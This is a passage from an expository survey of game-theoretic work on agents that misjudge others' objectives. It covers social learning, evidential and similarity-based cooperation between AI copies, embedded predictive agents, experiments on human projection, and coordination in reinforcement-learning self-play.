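Learning from other people's choices is risky, however, if one is even slightly wrong about their tastes. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, consider a large population trying to learn some fact about the world, such as the quality of a new product. Each person receives one private signal at the start, and then in every period meets someone at random and sees that person's choice. Choices depend on beliefs and tastes. If people know how tastes are distributed, they eventually learn the truth.

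Frick and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error about the distribution of tastes can stop people from learning the true quality. For any given quality, there is a mistaken view of the distribution, arbitrarily close to the correct one, that leads everyone to become certain of that quality whatever the true one is.

In a simplified version, quality and taste both run from 0 to 100, tastes are spread evenly, and people buy if their taste plus the quality they believe in exceeds 100. The true quality is 90 and everyone starts out knowing it, so 90 per cent of people buy. But everyone thinks tastes are slightly more alike than they are, running only from 0.5 to 99.5. People also judge quality from the latest purchases alone and assume that the buyers knew it. With this view of tastes, they take sales of 90 per cent to mean a quality of 89.6. In the next round 89.6 per cent buy, which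 implies a slightly lower quality again. Each round moves the belief 1 per cent of the remaining distance to 50, and after about 440 rounds it is within half a point. If the true quality is 10, the belief also ends up near 50.

This happens because the choices people observe depend on quality only through other people's beliefs, and the original signals count for less and less. Frick and colleagues call this "decoupling". By contrast, a single person who keeps receiving outside evidence and slightly misreads it ends up only slightly wrong. The producers in Murooka and Yamamoto's model also receive new evidence in every period, but they fail because their predictions of each other get worse over time.

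Underestimating the variety of tastes resembles taste projection, except that everybody has the same wrong belief about tastes instead of one centred on their own. Frick and colleagues also show that learning is more robust when there are fewer possibilities to distinguish. If the product's quality could only be 10 or 90, people would expect sales of either 9.6 or 90.4 per cent, so sales of 90 per cent would convince them that the quality was 90. Frick and colleagues suggest that a central bank or consumer agency may therefore do better to release vague information than precise information.

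### Small and large samples

Two groups can also keep failing to coordinate when nobody is mistaken about anyone's preferences. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) studies two large populations whose members meet at random to play a coordination game. Newcomers gradually replace existing players. Each newcomer looks at the choices of a few members of the other population and adopts the best response to that sample.

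If everyone samples the same number of people, and that number is larger than one, the populations end up coordinating from almost any starting point. A mixture of sample sizes can prevent this. Suppose opera lovers value meeting at the opera 20 times as much as meeting at the football, and football lovers have the reverse preference. If half of each population sample 3 people and half sample 1,000, there is a stable state in which 77 per cent of each population go to their own favourite and 65 per cent of pairs miss each other.

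An opera lover should go to the opera if more than 1 in 21 football lovers go there. In the stable state 23 per cent do, so almost all opera lovers with a large sample go to the opera. Those with a small sample go only if at least one of the three people they sampled went, so 54 per cent of them go. Each group makes up half of the opera lovers, so 77 per cent of opera lovers go to the opera overall. By symmetry, 77 per cent of football lovers go to the football.

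The people who give way are the ones making a mistake, since an opera lover would average 4.6 at the opera and only 0.77 at the football. But their mistake makes it worthwhile for the well informed to hold out. Arigapudi and colleagues think housing markets may work like this, with first-time buyers facing experienced investors. The state is stable only against small disturbances, and populations that start far enough away from it can still end up coordinating. Even so, the example shows that persistent miscoordination is weak evidence for a naive belief.

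### When a wrong model displaces a correct one

In all these models, agents keep the hypotheses they started with. Over a longer period, firms with poor models might go bankrupt, or engineers might replace software that performs badly. He and Libgober ask whether such selection favours correct models. They imagine a society with two groups, each with its own model of the game. Members meet at random, recognise each other's group, fit their models to what they observe, and play a best response. The group with the higher actual payoffs grows.

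A firm with a correct model can earn less than a rival with a wrong one. Suppose two firms each choose a quantity, and the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus the total quantity. If both have a correct model, they produce 4 each and earn 16 each. A newcomer facing one such firm wrongly believes that each extra unit lowers the price by 0.5 instead of 1, and it infers the rest of the demand curve from the prices it sees. He and Libgober's formula implies that the newcomer produces 6. Its rival responds by producing 3, so the newcomer earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The newcomer also predicts the price exactly, because it underestimates demand when little is for sale, and this offsets its error about the slope.

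If all firms made this error, each would produce 4.8 and earn only 11.52. A firm that then entered with the correct model would earn even less, 10.24, so the error would persist even though it had made every firm poorer.

The newcomer gains because its error commits it to a high output and its rival can anticipate this. He and Libgober point out that if players could not recognise each other's group, but still knew how opponents behave on average, the correct model would never do strictly worse than a wrong one. A wrong model also has no advantage when a player's payoff doesn't depend on what others do.

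A wrong model may do badly while it is rare but well once it is common. In one of He and Libgober's examples, two players each invest 1 or 2. The payoffs below use one choice of numbers that meets their conditions.

| | Other invests 1 | Other invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest 1** | 2 | 3 |
| **Invest 2** | 0.5 | 2.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so players with a correct model always invest 1. Players with the wrong model overestimate how much one player's investment raises the return on the other's, especially when they have seen mostly low investments. When these players are rare, they invest 2 against everyone and get 0.5 from most encounters, while the others get 2. When they are common, they mostly see high investments and overestimate less. They then invest 2 with each other and get 2.5 each, but invest only 1 against the others, who get 2.

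The corridor robots show how a naive belief might fare under this kind of selection. Suppose every encounter is between a meal robot and a linen robot, and informed robots take turns with each other, averaging 2.5 each. An informed robot that recognises a naive one backs up and gets 2, while the naive robot drives on and gets 3. Two naive robots get 0 each. While naive robots were rare, they would therefore do better than average and become more common. They would then meet each other more often, and their advantage would disappear once one robot in five was naive. Both kinds would then average 2.4, slightly less than if every robot had been informed.

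## Agents that expect others to decide as they do

An agent can expect the others to make the same choice as itself, whatever that is, without attributing its own objective to them and working out what they will do. In the corridor, a robot that assumes the other shares its objective drives on. A robot that expects the other to make the same choice compares driving on together, which gives each robot 0, with backing up together, which gives each 1, so it backs up. When both robots reason this way, they do better than in the naive standoff, though both would gain if either one went first.

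Researchers usually study this belief with the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player's payoffs are as follows, and the other player's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Both forms of naive belief lead to defection in this prisoner's dilemma. The same-type belief is true, since the game is symmetric, but a player who holds it still defects because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. A player with the common-payoff belief thinks that both players want the outcome that gives it 3, so it defects and expects the other to cooperate. But a player who expects the other to match its choice cooperates, because mutual cooperation gives it 2 and mutual defection gives it 1.

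### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

The other player may be an exact copy of the agent, running the same program on the same inputs. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that most humans never face this situation, but that it could be common for software, since different people may use copies of the same agent to act for them.

Whether the copies should cooperate depends on how an agent evaluates its options. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own choice as evidence about what others will do, and recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that evidence. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. In the table, a player gets 2 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself, so whatever the other does, cooperating gives it 1 less than defecting. An evidential reasoner still cooperates if the other player's probability of cooperating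 is more than 1/2 higher given its own cooperation than given its own defection. With an exact copy, that probability is 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it cooperates. With a stranger whose choice is unrelated to its own, the probability is the same either way, so it defects. A causal reasoner defects in both cases because its choice has no influence on the other's.

Similarity can also be a matter of degree. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines a "b-similarity equilibrium", in which an agent considering a different strategy treats its own switch as evidence that similar agents will switch too. At b = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy, and b = 1 covers exact copies. When b is above a threshold, full cooperation is the only such equilibrium. The threshold is 1/2 or 2/3 in the games for which the paper gives figures.

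The causal decision theorist objects that defecting adds 1 to the player's payoff whether or not the copy cooperates, and that cooperating only gives the player good news about the copy's choice without affecting it. Calvinists who believed in predestination were in a similar position if they worked hard to show that God had already chosen them, since the work could not affect God's choice. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013) use this example in *Evidential equilibria*. They also consider the usual form of the objection, which is that a player who is sure the other will cooperate should defect and take 3. They reply that the player is sure of this only as long as it cooperates itself. If it decides to defect, a like-minded opponent will do the same, and both will get 1.

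The reply is strong for exact copies, because one copy can never defect while the other cooperates, so neither can get the 3. It is weaker for agents that are merely similar, since one may well defect while the other cooperates. Dhami and al-Nowaihi call evidential reasoning a heuristic or bias and defend it as a description of how people think, without claiming that it is fully rational. Philosophers have argued about the underlying question since Nozick raised it in 1969.

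### Evidential equilibrium

Dhami and al-Nowaihi describe a player's expectations with a social projection function, Pᵢ. For each strategy σᵢ that player i might choose, Pᵢ(σᵢ) is what i would then expect the others to do. A causal reasoner's function is constant. A player who expects others to match its choice has the identity function. In an evidential equilibrium, each player chooses the σᵢ that maximises

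πᵢ(σᵢ, Pᵢ(σᵢ))

where πᵢ is its payoff. The equilibrium is consistent if everyone's expectations turn out to be correct. When all the projection functions are constant, the consistent evidential equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria.

If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have the identity function, both cooperate and the equilibrium is consistent. If instead player 2 is a causal reasoner who expects player 1 to cooperate, player 1 cooperates and gets 0, while player 2 defects and gets 3. This is still an evidential equilibrium because each player does what is best given its expectations, but player 1 wrongly expected player 2 to cooperate.

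Robot B was wrong about A's payoffs at the charging bay. Player 1, by contrast, already knows player 2's payoffs but needs to know how player 2 reasons.

### Agents that can see how different they are

Designers can avoid the philosophical dispute by building agents that check whether they are alike. Dhami and al-Nowaihi describe a contest that Howard ran in 1988 between five copies of a program that always defected and five copies of one that cooperated only with its own copies. The second program earned more. As Conitzer and Oesterheld note, two designers who both submit such a program are in equilibrium, because if either submitted anything else, the other's program would defect. But the arrangement is fragile, because the two programs have to be identical.

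Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, replace the comparison of programs with a single number that tells each agent roughly how different the two are. In their simplest example, each designer picks a threshold θ, and the agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most θ. The perceived difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate.

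Suppose designer 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9. The true difference is now 0.1, so agent 1 cooperates only when Z is at most 0.8, which happens 80 per cent of the time. Agent 2, whose threshold is still 1, cooperates 90 per cent of the time. If agent 2's cooperation is worth 3 to designer 1, designer 1 gains 0.2 from defecting more often and loses 0.3 from agent 2's defections. If it is worth 2, as in the table above, the gain and loss are equal. In both cases designer 1 has no reason to change, so full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the game between the designers. A causal reasoner can accept this argument, because a designer's choice of threshold does affect how the other agent behaves.

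Full cooperation isn't the only equilibrium. The agents are also in equilibrium if they share any threshold between 0 and 1, including 0.5, at which each cooperates half the time. Any pair of thresholds at or below 0 is an equilibrium too, and both agents then always defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, any outcome can occur in equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Some of these outcomes give one player more than the other. But if the measure is symmetric, is lowest for copies and meets one further condition, then the best equilibrium in symmetric games with additive payoffs like these gives both players the same payoff.

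Agents don't easily learn to cooperate in this way. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation yields −1 and mutual defection yields −5. The networks generally defected when they just took turns learning to respond to each other. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs partly cooperated, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. These networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but then unlearned some of that cooperation.

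### Agents that predict their own actions

In these models, the agents are given a projection function or a reliable signal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that instead learn from experience how closely their choices match those of others. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its hypotheses about its surroundings on what it observes, but not on its own choice of action. Each of an embedded agent's hypotheses describes an entire "universe", including the agent's own behavior and everyone else's. The agent therefore predicts its own actions and treats them as evidence. If it thinks the other player may be a copy of itself, its own cooperation makes it expect more cooperation from that player.

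In the leading example, two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own. If an agent currently assigns probability b to the other being a copy, then cooperating adds b to its estimated probability that the other cooperates, so it cooperates once b exceeds 1/2.

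Suppose α is 0.1. Both agents defect in the first round and see that their choices matched. Since a copy was certain to match but a stranger might not have, b rises. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the policies in the pool always defect against a defector, and that each round of defection rules out half of the rest. Then b goes from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.504, and in the fifth round both agents start cooperating and never stop. If α had been 0.04, b would have levelled off at 0.45 and both agents would have defected forever, because they could never rule out that the other was a stranger who always defects against a defector.

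The outcome therefore depends on α, and the paper argues for a high value on grounds of simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so it should start with a higher probability. This is a good reason to think a copy is more likely than any particular stranger. But there are many possible strangers, and the argument doesn't show that a copy is more likely than all of them combined.

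The resting point of such agents is a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, when it treats its actions as evidence about what the others will do.
2. Each agent's beliefs predict the actual course of play correctly. In the approximate version, the predicted and actual distributions may differ by up to ε.

Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can meet both conditions, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. An agent that is certain to cooperate gives defection a probability of zero, so what it should expect if it defects is undefined. The paper therefore starts with beliefs that are not quite certain. If the agent gives probability 1 − δ to both agents cooperating and δ to both defecting, it expects the other to defect if it defects itself, however small δ is, so it cooperates. If it instead gives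 probability δ to defecting alone, it expects to get 3 by defecting, so it defects. As δ approaches zero, both sets of beliefs approach certainty that both agents cooperate. Whether cooperation is an equilibrium therefore depends entirely on what the agent believes would happen if it defected, even though it never does in that equilibrium.

### Grain of truth

The paper proves that embedded agents who play a repeated game, observe all of each other's actions and know their own payoffs approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. For any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof requires each agent to initially assign positive probability to every possible action and to the actual universe. The second condition is called a grain of truth.

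If an agent initially gives the truth any positive probability w, however small, its expected prediction errors over all future rounds, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, add up to at most −log w. When w is one in a thousand, this limit is about 10 bits, so the agent can't keep making large errors forever.

The assumption is hard to satisfy because the actual universe contains the other agents, whose behaviour depends on their own beliefs. Suppose agent 1's policy is missing from agent 2's list of hypotheses. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from agent 1's list. Adding that response to agent 1's list changes agent 1's policy again, and so on. The paper constructs a set of hypotheses that avoids this regress, but only for idealised agents that consider every computable universe. A naive agent that considers only behaviour consistent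 with its own objective may lack a grain of truth, in which case the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

### False copies

Even an agent whose beliefs contain a grain of truth can keep believing, wrongly, that it faces a copy of itself. Suppose an agent with α = 0.6 meets a program that cooperates unconditionally. The agent cooperates because it thinks it is probably facing a copy, and the program cooperates too, as a copy would. If 5 per cent of the policies in the pool always cooperate with a cooperator, the agent gradually becomes about 97 per cent sure that the program is a copy. It predicts every move correctly but gets 2 in every round, when it could get 3 by defecting.

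The agent would discover its mistake if it defected once and saw the other cooperate. But it expects defecting to get it 1, so it never tries, and its mistaken belief is self-confirming. An agent with α = 0.1 would have learned the truth in the first round by defecting while the other cooperated.

If two agents are each convinced that the other will match their choice, both cooperate and neither belief is ever tested, even if each would have cooperated whatever the other did. An agent that believed its own cooperation physically caused the other's would behave the same way, and its observations would fit that belief equally well.

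Seeing each other's positions was enough to bring the two waiting robots to a Nash equilibrium. More generally, Kalai and Lehrer proved in the 1990s that when ordinary Bayesian agents observe everyone's actions in a repeated game, any subjective equilibrium they reach produces the same behaviour as some Nash equilibrium. This isn't true of embedded agents, because an embedded agent can be right about what another agent does but wrong about how that agent's choice is linked to its own. The paper therefore also defines an embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents share one account of how their choices are linked, such as a designer's guarantee that they are copies. Some subjective embedded equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium does.

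An agent that can learn will quickly discover that it has mistaken a defector for a copy. With α = 0.6, it cooperates in the first round and gets 0. It then knows that the other agent is not a copy and defects from then on, so its total payoff is only 1 lower than if it had defected from the start. An agent with a fixed projection function loses 1 in every round, as does an agent that meets a new defector each round and does not apply what it learned from earlier ones.

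### Choosing what would be best if everyone chose it

People may also, for moral reasons, act as if others will match their choice, without believing it. In a Kantian equilibrium, which economists associate with John Roemer, each player takes the action that would be best if everybody took it. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, reports that critics have called this "magical thinking" and "voodoo causation". Istrate replies that people do reason this way, so the consequences are useful to know.

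Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* falls between the two extremes. It gives weight κ to the payoff it would get if everyone did the same, and 1 − κ to its actual payoff. With the payoffs used here for the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains 1 in actual payoff and loses 1 in the payoff if everyone did it, so the agent cooperates whenever κ exceeds 1/2, not only when κ is 1, as Istrate claims. An evidential reasoner cooperates above the same threshold of similarity to the other player, so we can't tell from a player's cooperation whether it comes from a moral principle or a belief about the other player.

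Sometimes the best common plan is to randomise. In a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter, 20 people can each send in their name, and a sender wins a prize only if nobody else sends one. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if no one does. The best common plan is for each person to send their name with probability 1/20, which gives a 38 per cent chance that somebody wins. Similarly, the corridor robots earn 1.56 each on average if each drives on with probability 3/8, which is more than they earn if both back up. In general, though, finding the best common mixture is NP-hard even with two players.

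Kantian players can do badly when several actions would be equally good if everyone took them. In one of Istrate's games, each of two actions gives both players 5 if they both choose it. If the players choose different ones, they get 1 and 2, the worst payoffs in the game. Istrate measures this kind of loss with the price of miscoordination. This is the payoff when everyone takes the same best action, divided by the worst payoff when everyone randomises among the best actions in the same way.

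The result covers symmetric games in which, for any combination of actions, some single action would leave everyone at least as well off if they all took it. With k players and r equally good actions, the price ranges from 1, when mismatches do no harm, to r^(k−1). It reaches the upper limit when each player picks one of the r actions at random and a mismatch pays nothing. Each of the other k − 1 players matches the first with probability 1/r, so they all match with probability 1/r^(k−1), and the average payoff is that fraction of the payoff from matching. If five friends choose separately among three equally good restaurants, and the evening is worthless unless all five pick the same one, the price is 3⁴, or 81.

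If five friends assumed only that they shared a goal for the evening, they would still see that they might choose different restaurants, and they might all go to the one where they last met. A friend who is sure that the others will choose whatever she chooses has no reason to look for such a clue, because any of the three restaurants seems certain to work.

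## Experiments with people

In 1977, Ross, Greene and House showed that people who make a particular choice tend to think it is more common than people who choose differently do. This is called the false-consensus effect. According to Breitmoser's review, many experiments have since confirmed it, and it is strongest toward people who seem similar to oneself.

The effect need not be a mistake, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989. Suppose you have no idea how many people like a new dish, so every share from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. You try it and like it. By Bayes' rule, this sample of one should lead you to expect that two thirds of people like it. Someone who tried it and disliked it should expect one third, so your estimates would differ by 33 percentage points without either of you making an error.

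Projection is therefore a bias only if people give their own position too much weight, and the evidence on that is mixed. Breitmoser cites a 1987 study by Hoch, in which most people would have predicted others better if they had relied on their own position more. But Krueger and Clement found in 1994 that people continued to project even when they had information that contradicted their projections. Engelmann and Strobel found that the bias disappears only if people are given the relevant information and can use it with almost no effort.

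The predictions in the *Failures in Forecasting* experiment are harder to explain as sound statistics. Workers stated how much more of a tedious task they were willing to do, some after doing only a little of it and others when already tired. A separate group, who also worked on the task, predicted the answers of fresh and tired workers. The predictors' own tiredness affected their predictions, although they knew which workers were tired and could learn little more from their own state at that moment.

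People can also give too little weight to their own type as evidence about others. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) gave participants types drawn from urns and asked them to guess another participant's type. If one urn is two-thirds red, another is two-thirds blue, and a coin toss decides which urn everyone draws from, then drawing red raises the chance that the next person draws red from 1/2 to 5/9. In the experiment, 50 to 70 per cent of participants ignored the information in their own type, and there was little sign that anyone gave it too much weight. Perhaps people project a feeling or a choice more readily than a colour assigned by an experimenter.

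### The self-similarity experiment

In a game, a player's action may also match what they expect of others because the expectation led them to choose it. Experimenters in the 1970s found that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma tend to expect the other player to act as they do. Rubinstein and Salant (2016), in *Isn't everyone like me?*, show why this is weak evidence of projection. They had 184 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma and rank its four outcomes. For 36 per cent, mutual cooperation was the best outcome and cooperating alone was the worst, so expecting cooperation was a good reason for them to cooperate. Another 39 per cent ranked the outcomes by their own earnings, so defecting was best for them whatever they expected the other player to do.

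Rubinstein and Salant's main experiment used a game in which strategy and projection have opposite effects. The player's payoff is listed first.

| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 30, 30 | 30, 70 |
| **Player chooses B** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

Action A pays 30 for certain, while B is a gamble that the opponent will choose A. A player who wants the highest average payoff should choose B if the opponent has more than a 3/7 (about 43 per cent) chance of choosing A. A cautious player would need a higher probability. So among players who care about their own payoffs, those who think the opponent is more likely to choose A should choose A less often themselves.

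The participants were current and former students in many countries, nearly all of whom had taken a course in game theory. They first ranked the four outcomes. Half of them then chose an action before estimating how many of the several hundred other players would choose A, and the other half estimated first. The experimenters promised to pay five randomly chosen pairs according to the result of their game. After exclusions, 547 participants remained. Rubinstein and Salant classified 74 per cent of them as "materialistic", meaning that they ranked choosing B against A as the single best outcome and B against B as the single worst.

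The materialistic players' beliefs were the reverse of what strategy requires.

| | Average estimate by those who chose A | Average estimate by those who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice first (204 players) | 60.4% choose A | 46.3% choose A |
| Estimate first (204 players) | 58.7% choose A | 51.0% choose A |

Among players who chose before estimating what others would do, only 11 per cent of those who expected less than 20 per cent of the others to choose A chose it themselves, compared with 85 per cent of those who expected 80 to 99 per cent to choose it. The lowest group had only nine people, but the share choosing A rose steadily across the groups in between. The pattern was weaker when players gave their estimates first. Rubinstein and Salant suggest that the question made these players think harder about their opponent.

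The result is good evidence that people expect others to act as they do, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to. About 68 per cent of those who chose first picked A, so even the players who chose A underestimated how many others would. Sound statistical reasoning could also produce a gap as large as the one between the two groups. Suppose a statistician's prior information is worth as much as seeing six other people's choices, 54 per cent of them A. If she counts her own choice as a seventh, she will estimate that 61 per cent of people choose A if she chose it herself, and 46 per cent if she chose B. The players' estimates were almost exactly the same.

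It is also unclear what the players projected. Rubinstein and Salant's argument assumes that players' beliefs are unrelated to their attitudes to risk. Suppose instead that players hold the same-type belief, so that cautious players think everyone is cautious. In the symmetric equilibrium of each player's subjective game, everyone chooses A just often enough to make the two actions equally attractive. That is 43 per cent of the time for a player who cares only about the average payoff, and 65 per cent for a cautious player who values money by its square root. Cautious players therefore choose A more often and expect others to choose it more often too. If half the players are of each kind, those who choose A will on average expect 57 per cent of others to do so, and those who choose B will expect 51 per cent. This gap of 5 points is smaller than the 14 points among players who chose first,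 but close to the 8 points among those who gave their estimates first. A naive equilibrium could account for part of the pattern even if no player assumes that others will copy their choice.

The wording of the question may matter too. Bauer and Wolff (2018) compared three ways of asking players for their beliefs, and found projection when they asked about all the other players or an unspecified one. When they asked about the player's actual opponent, people tended to give answers that justified the choice they had already made. Rubinstein and Salant asked about the whole population, and in their game a player who wanted to justify choosing A would have predicted that the opponent would choose B. Asking about the opponent might therefore have narrowed the gap or even reversed it.

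### Expecting others to project

Economic models differ on whether people allow for others' tendency to project. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on information. Madarász, Danz and Wang (2014), in *Biases of Others*, gave participants the roles of principal and agent, economists' terms for someone like a manager and someone like an employee. The principals estimated how often agents would succeed at a task. Principals in the informed treatment had information about the task that the agents lacked, while those in the uninformed treatment did not. The informed principals overestimated the agents' success, as if the agents had the information too.

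The agents anticipated this. When the researchers asked them to guess the principals' estimates, they guessed higher if the principals were informed. They also chose incentive schemes that reflected this expectation, and in the 2018 version of the study they invested less as a result. An employee who thinks the manager expects too much has good reason to avoid a deal that depends on the manager's forecast.

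The experiment also tested Madarász's projection equilibrium, in which people foresee only part of others' projection because they are projecting too. Suppose that agents succeed 40 per cent of the time and that anyone with the missing information would always succeed. A principal who projects to degree ρ = 0.5 will estimate a success rate of 70 per cent, halfway between 40 and 100. An agent with the same ρ gives equal weight to the principal being informed and to the principal being as ignorant as the agent, and so expects an estimate of 55 per cent, foreseeing half of the principal's error. In general, the part of the error that the agent doesn't foresee is ρ² times the difference between the two success rates, which here is a quarter of 60, or 15 points.

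In *The Biases of Others*, Madarász, Danz and Wang (2018) estimated how far people projected and how far they anticipated others' projection. They report that the two distributions matched closely, as the model predicts. This is evidence against models in which people are completely blind to others' projection, such as Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' model of taste projection. Madarász adds that the participants anticipated projection without much feedback, so they probably understood it before the experiment.

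But it is easier to foresee that someone will overestimate what you know than that they will misjudge what you want. In the battle of the sexes, Ana would have to know that Ben likes football and also realise that he thinks she does too. The agents only had to consider what a better-informed person would expect of them.

### Seven auction experiments

Some researchers have explained overbidding by risk aversion, which fitted the bids in auctions where each bidder had a private value. Others have explained it by cursed equilibrium, which fitted the bids when the object had a common value. Breitmoser noticed that these studies also made different assumptions about how well bidders predict each other. To compare the explanations on equal terms, he pooled the data from seven experiments used in earlier studies, including auctions with independent private values, related private values and common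 values.

He compared type projection, in which bidders overestimate the chance that rivals share their own value or signal, with risk aversion, cursed equilibrium and limited depth of reasoning. He based the comparison on quantal response equilibrium, in which players sometimes make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. His version also lets players misjudge how often others make mistakes. Otherwise, a model of bidders' payoffs could do badly just because its assumption about their beliefs was wrong.

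A flexible model can fit random quirks in the data, so Breitmoser also tested the models out of sample. He estimated their parameters from some of the experiments and predicted the bids in the rest. Type projection did best both in and out of sample, with a degree of projection of around 0.5. Risk aversion and cursedness did not capture any behaviour that projection had missed. The out-of-sample result is stronger because it means that roughly the same degree of projection works for different kinds of auction.

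However, the analysis infers bidders' beliefs from their bids, and other motives can produce the same bids. Breitmoser cites experiments in which bidders seemed to care about loser regret, the regret of losing an auction they could have won at a profit. He treats this as a consequence of projection, since people who expect close competition will worry about narrowly losing. But a bidder with correct beliefs might also feel this regret. For example, if two bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each unit of missed profit hurts twice as much as a unit of actual profit pleases, then in equilibrium each bids three quarters of their value, as would a taste projector with α = 0.5. Asking bidders what they think their rivals' values are would help separate the two explanations, because only the projector would give a biased answer.

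The urn experiment gives another reason for doubt. Fehrler and colleagues found that most people ignore a randomly drawn colour when they guess about others, and a bidder's value in a laboratory auction is a similar random draw. Breitmoser argues that bidders project anyway because a description of the distribution of values is hardly information they can readily use. He also expects projection to be stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody tells bidders anything about their rivals' values. That may be true, but by Dawes's argument bidders in that position are also more justified in relying on their own value.

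### Practice and correction

As the bidders in Breitmoser's data gained experience, they made fewer mistakes and predicted their rivals' mistakes better, but the estimated degree of projection stayed at about 0.5, possibly because taste projectors in private-value auctions win as often as they expect to. If a dislike of losing is the real cause of the estimated projection, there is no false belief for experience to correct. Teaching people about the bias seems to work better than practice, since Breitmoser reports that Engelmann and Strobel reduced it this way.

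A laboratory session is still short compared with years of working with the same colleagues or bidding in the same market. Rubinstein and Salant's participants played once, and the agents in the agency experiment had little feedback. These experiments therefore don't show whether people who deal with each other for years keep projecting.

These experiments also leave the naive equilibrium largely untested. In Rubinstein and Salant's game everyone faced the same payoffs, and in the agency experiment the participants differed in what information they had. A direct test would give two people different objectives without telling either about the other's, ask each what they think the other wants, and have them play the corridor game or the battle of the sexes many times. If naive beliefs cause the failures, the pairs who overestimate how much their objectives agree should miscoordinate most, and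 they should improve once the experimenter shows them each other's payoffs.

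## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

Experimenters can set every trained agent's objective exactly and pair agents from separate training runs, whereas with people they can only ask or infer what each participant thinks the others want. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action.

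### How self-play builds in the assumption

In self-play, one policy controls every player. Suppose robot A's maker trains a policy this way in a mock corridor, with a reward that puts meals first. The robot with the linen shares the policy and reward of the robot with the meal, so it soon learns to back up. Driving on with a meal then earns a high reward, so the robot with the meal does it more and more often. The resulting policy is a best response to partners that share its reward. In the hospital, it therefore behaves as an agent with a naive belief would, even if the network contains nothing like a belief about what other robots want.

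If training gives all the copies one shared reward, the policy acts as if it held the common-payoff belief. If each copy gets its own reward, calculated by the same formula, the policy acts as if it held the same-type belief.

The assumption is true when the partners are copies. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove a result for teams of this kind, whose members receive the same payoff, are interchangeable and all use one strategy. If no small change to the shared strategy would raise the team's payoff, the strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so even a drastic change by one member would not help.

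To see why, suppose one member could gain by switching to some action, and every member shifts a small probability δ toward that action. The chance that exactly one member's action changes is roughly proportional to δ, while the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to δ². For a small enough δ, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from multiple ones, so a small change to the shared strategy would have raised the payoff after all. A developer who has trained a shared policy until no small change improves it therefore can't improve the team by retraining one copy. The result holds approximately if the members' payoffs are only nearly equal.

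But the theorem does not cover a team in which an agent from outside replaces a member. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis that can each drive people home or to work. If both groups of passengers are large, each trip needs both taxis, so the team gets a reward of 1 when the taxis go the same way and 0 when they split up. Self-play can converge on home or on work, and both are Nash equilibria. If one training run converges on home and another on work, a taxi from the first run paired with a taxi from the second will get 0.

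In another version, each trip needs only one taxi, and the team gets 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they don't. The best shared strategy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which gives an average reward of 1.5. Taxis that learned this strategy in separate runs would also average 1.5 together, so separate training does harm only when different runs can settle on different conventions.

### Different random seeds

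A random seed fixes the chance events in a training run, such as the network's initial settings. Two runs with the same code and reward but different seeds can arrive at different conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 in training. Two agents from separate runs match one time in nine, so they average 0.11.

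Hu and colleagues propose Other-Play, a method that trains an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. The designers list the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping any of the nine levers, and the program draws one at random in each episode. The agent can no longer rely on its partner to pick the same one of the nine, so it learns to pull the 0.9 lever. Every other agent trained this way learns to do the same, so each gets 0.9.

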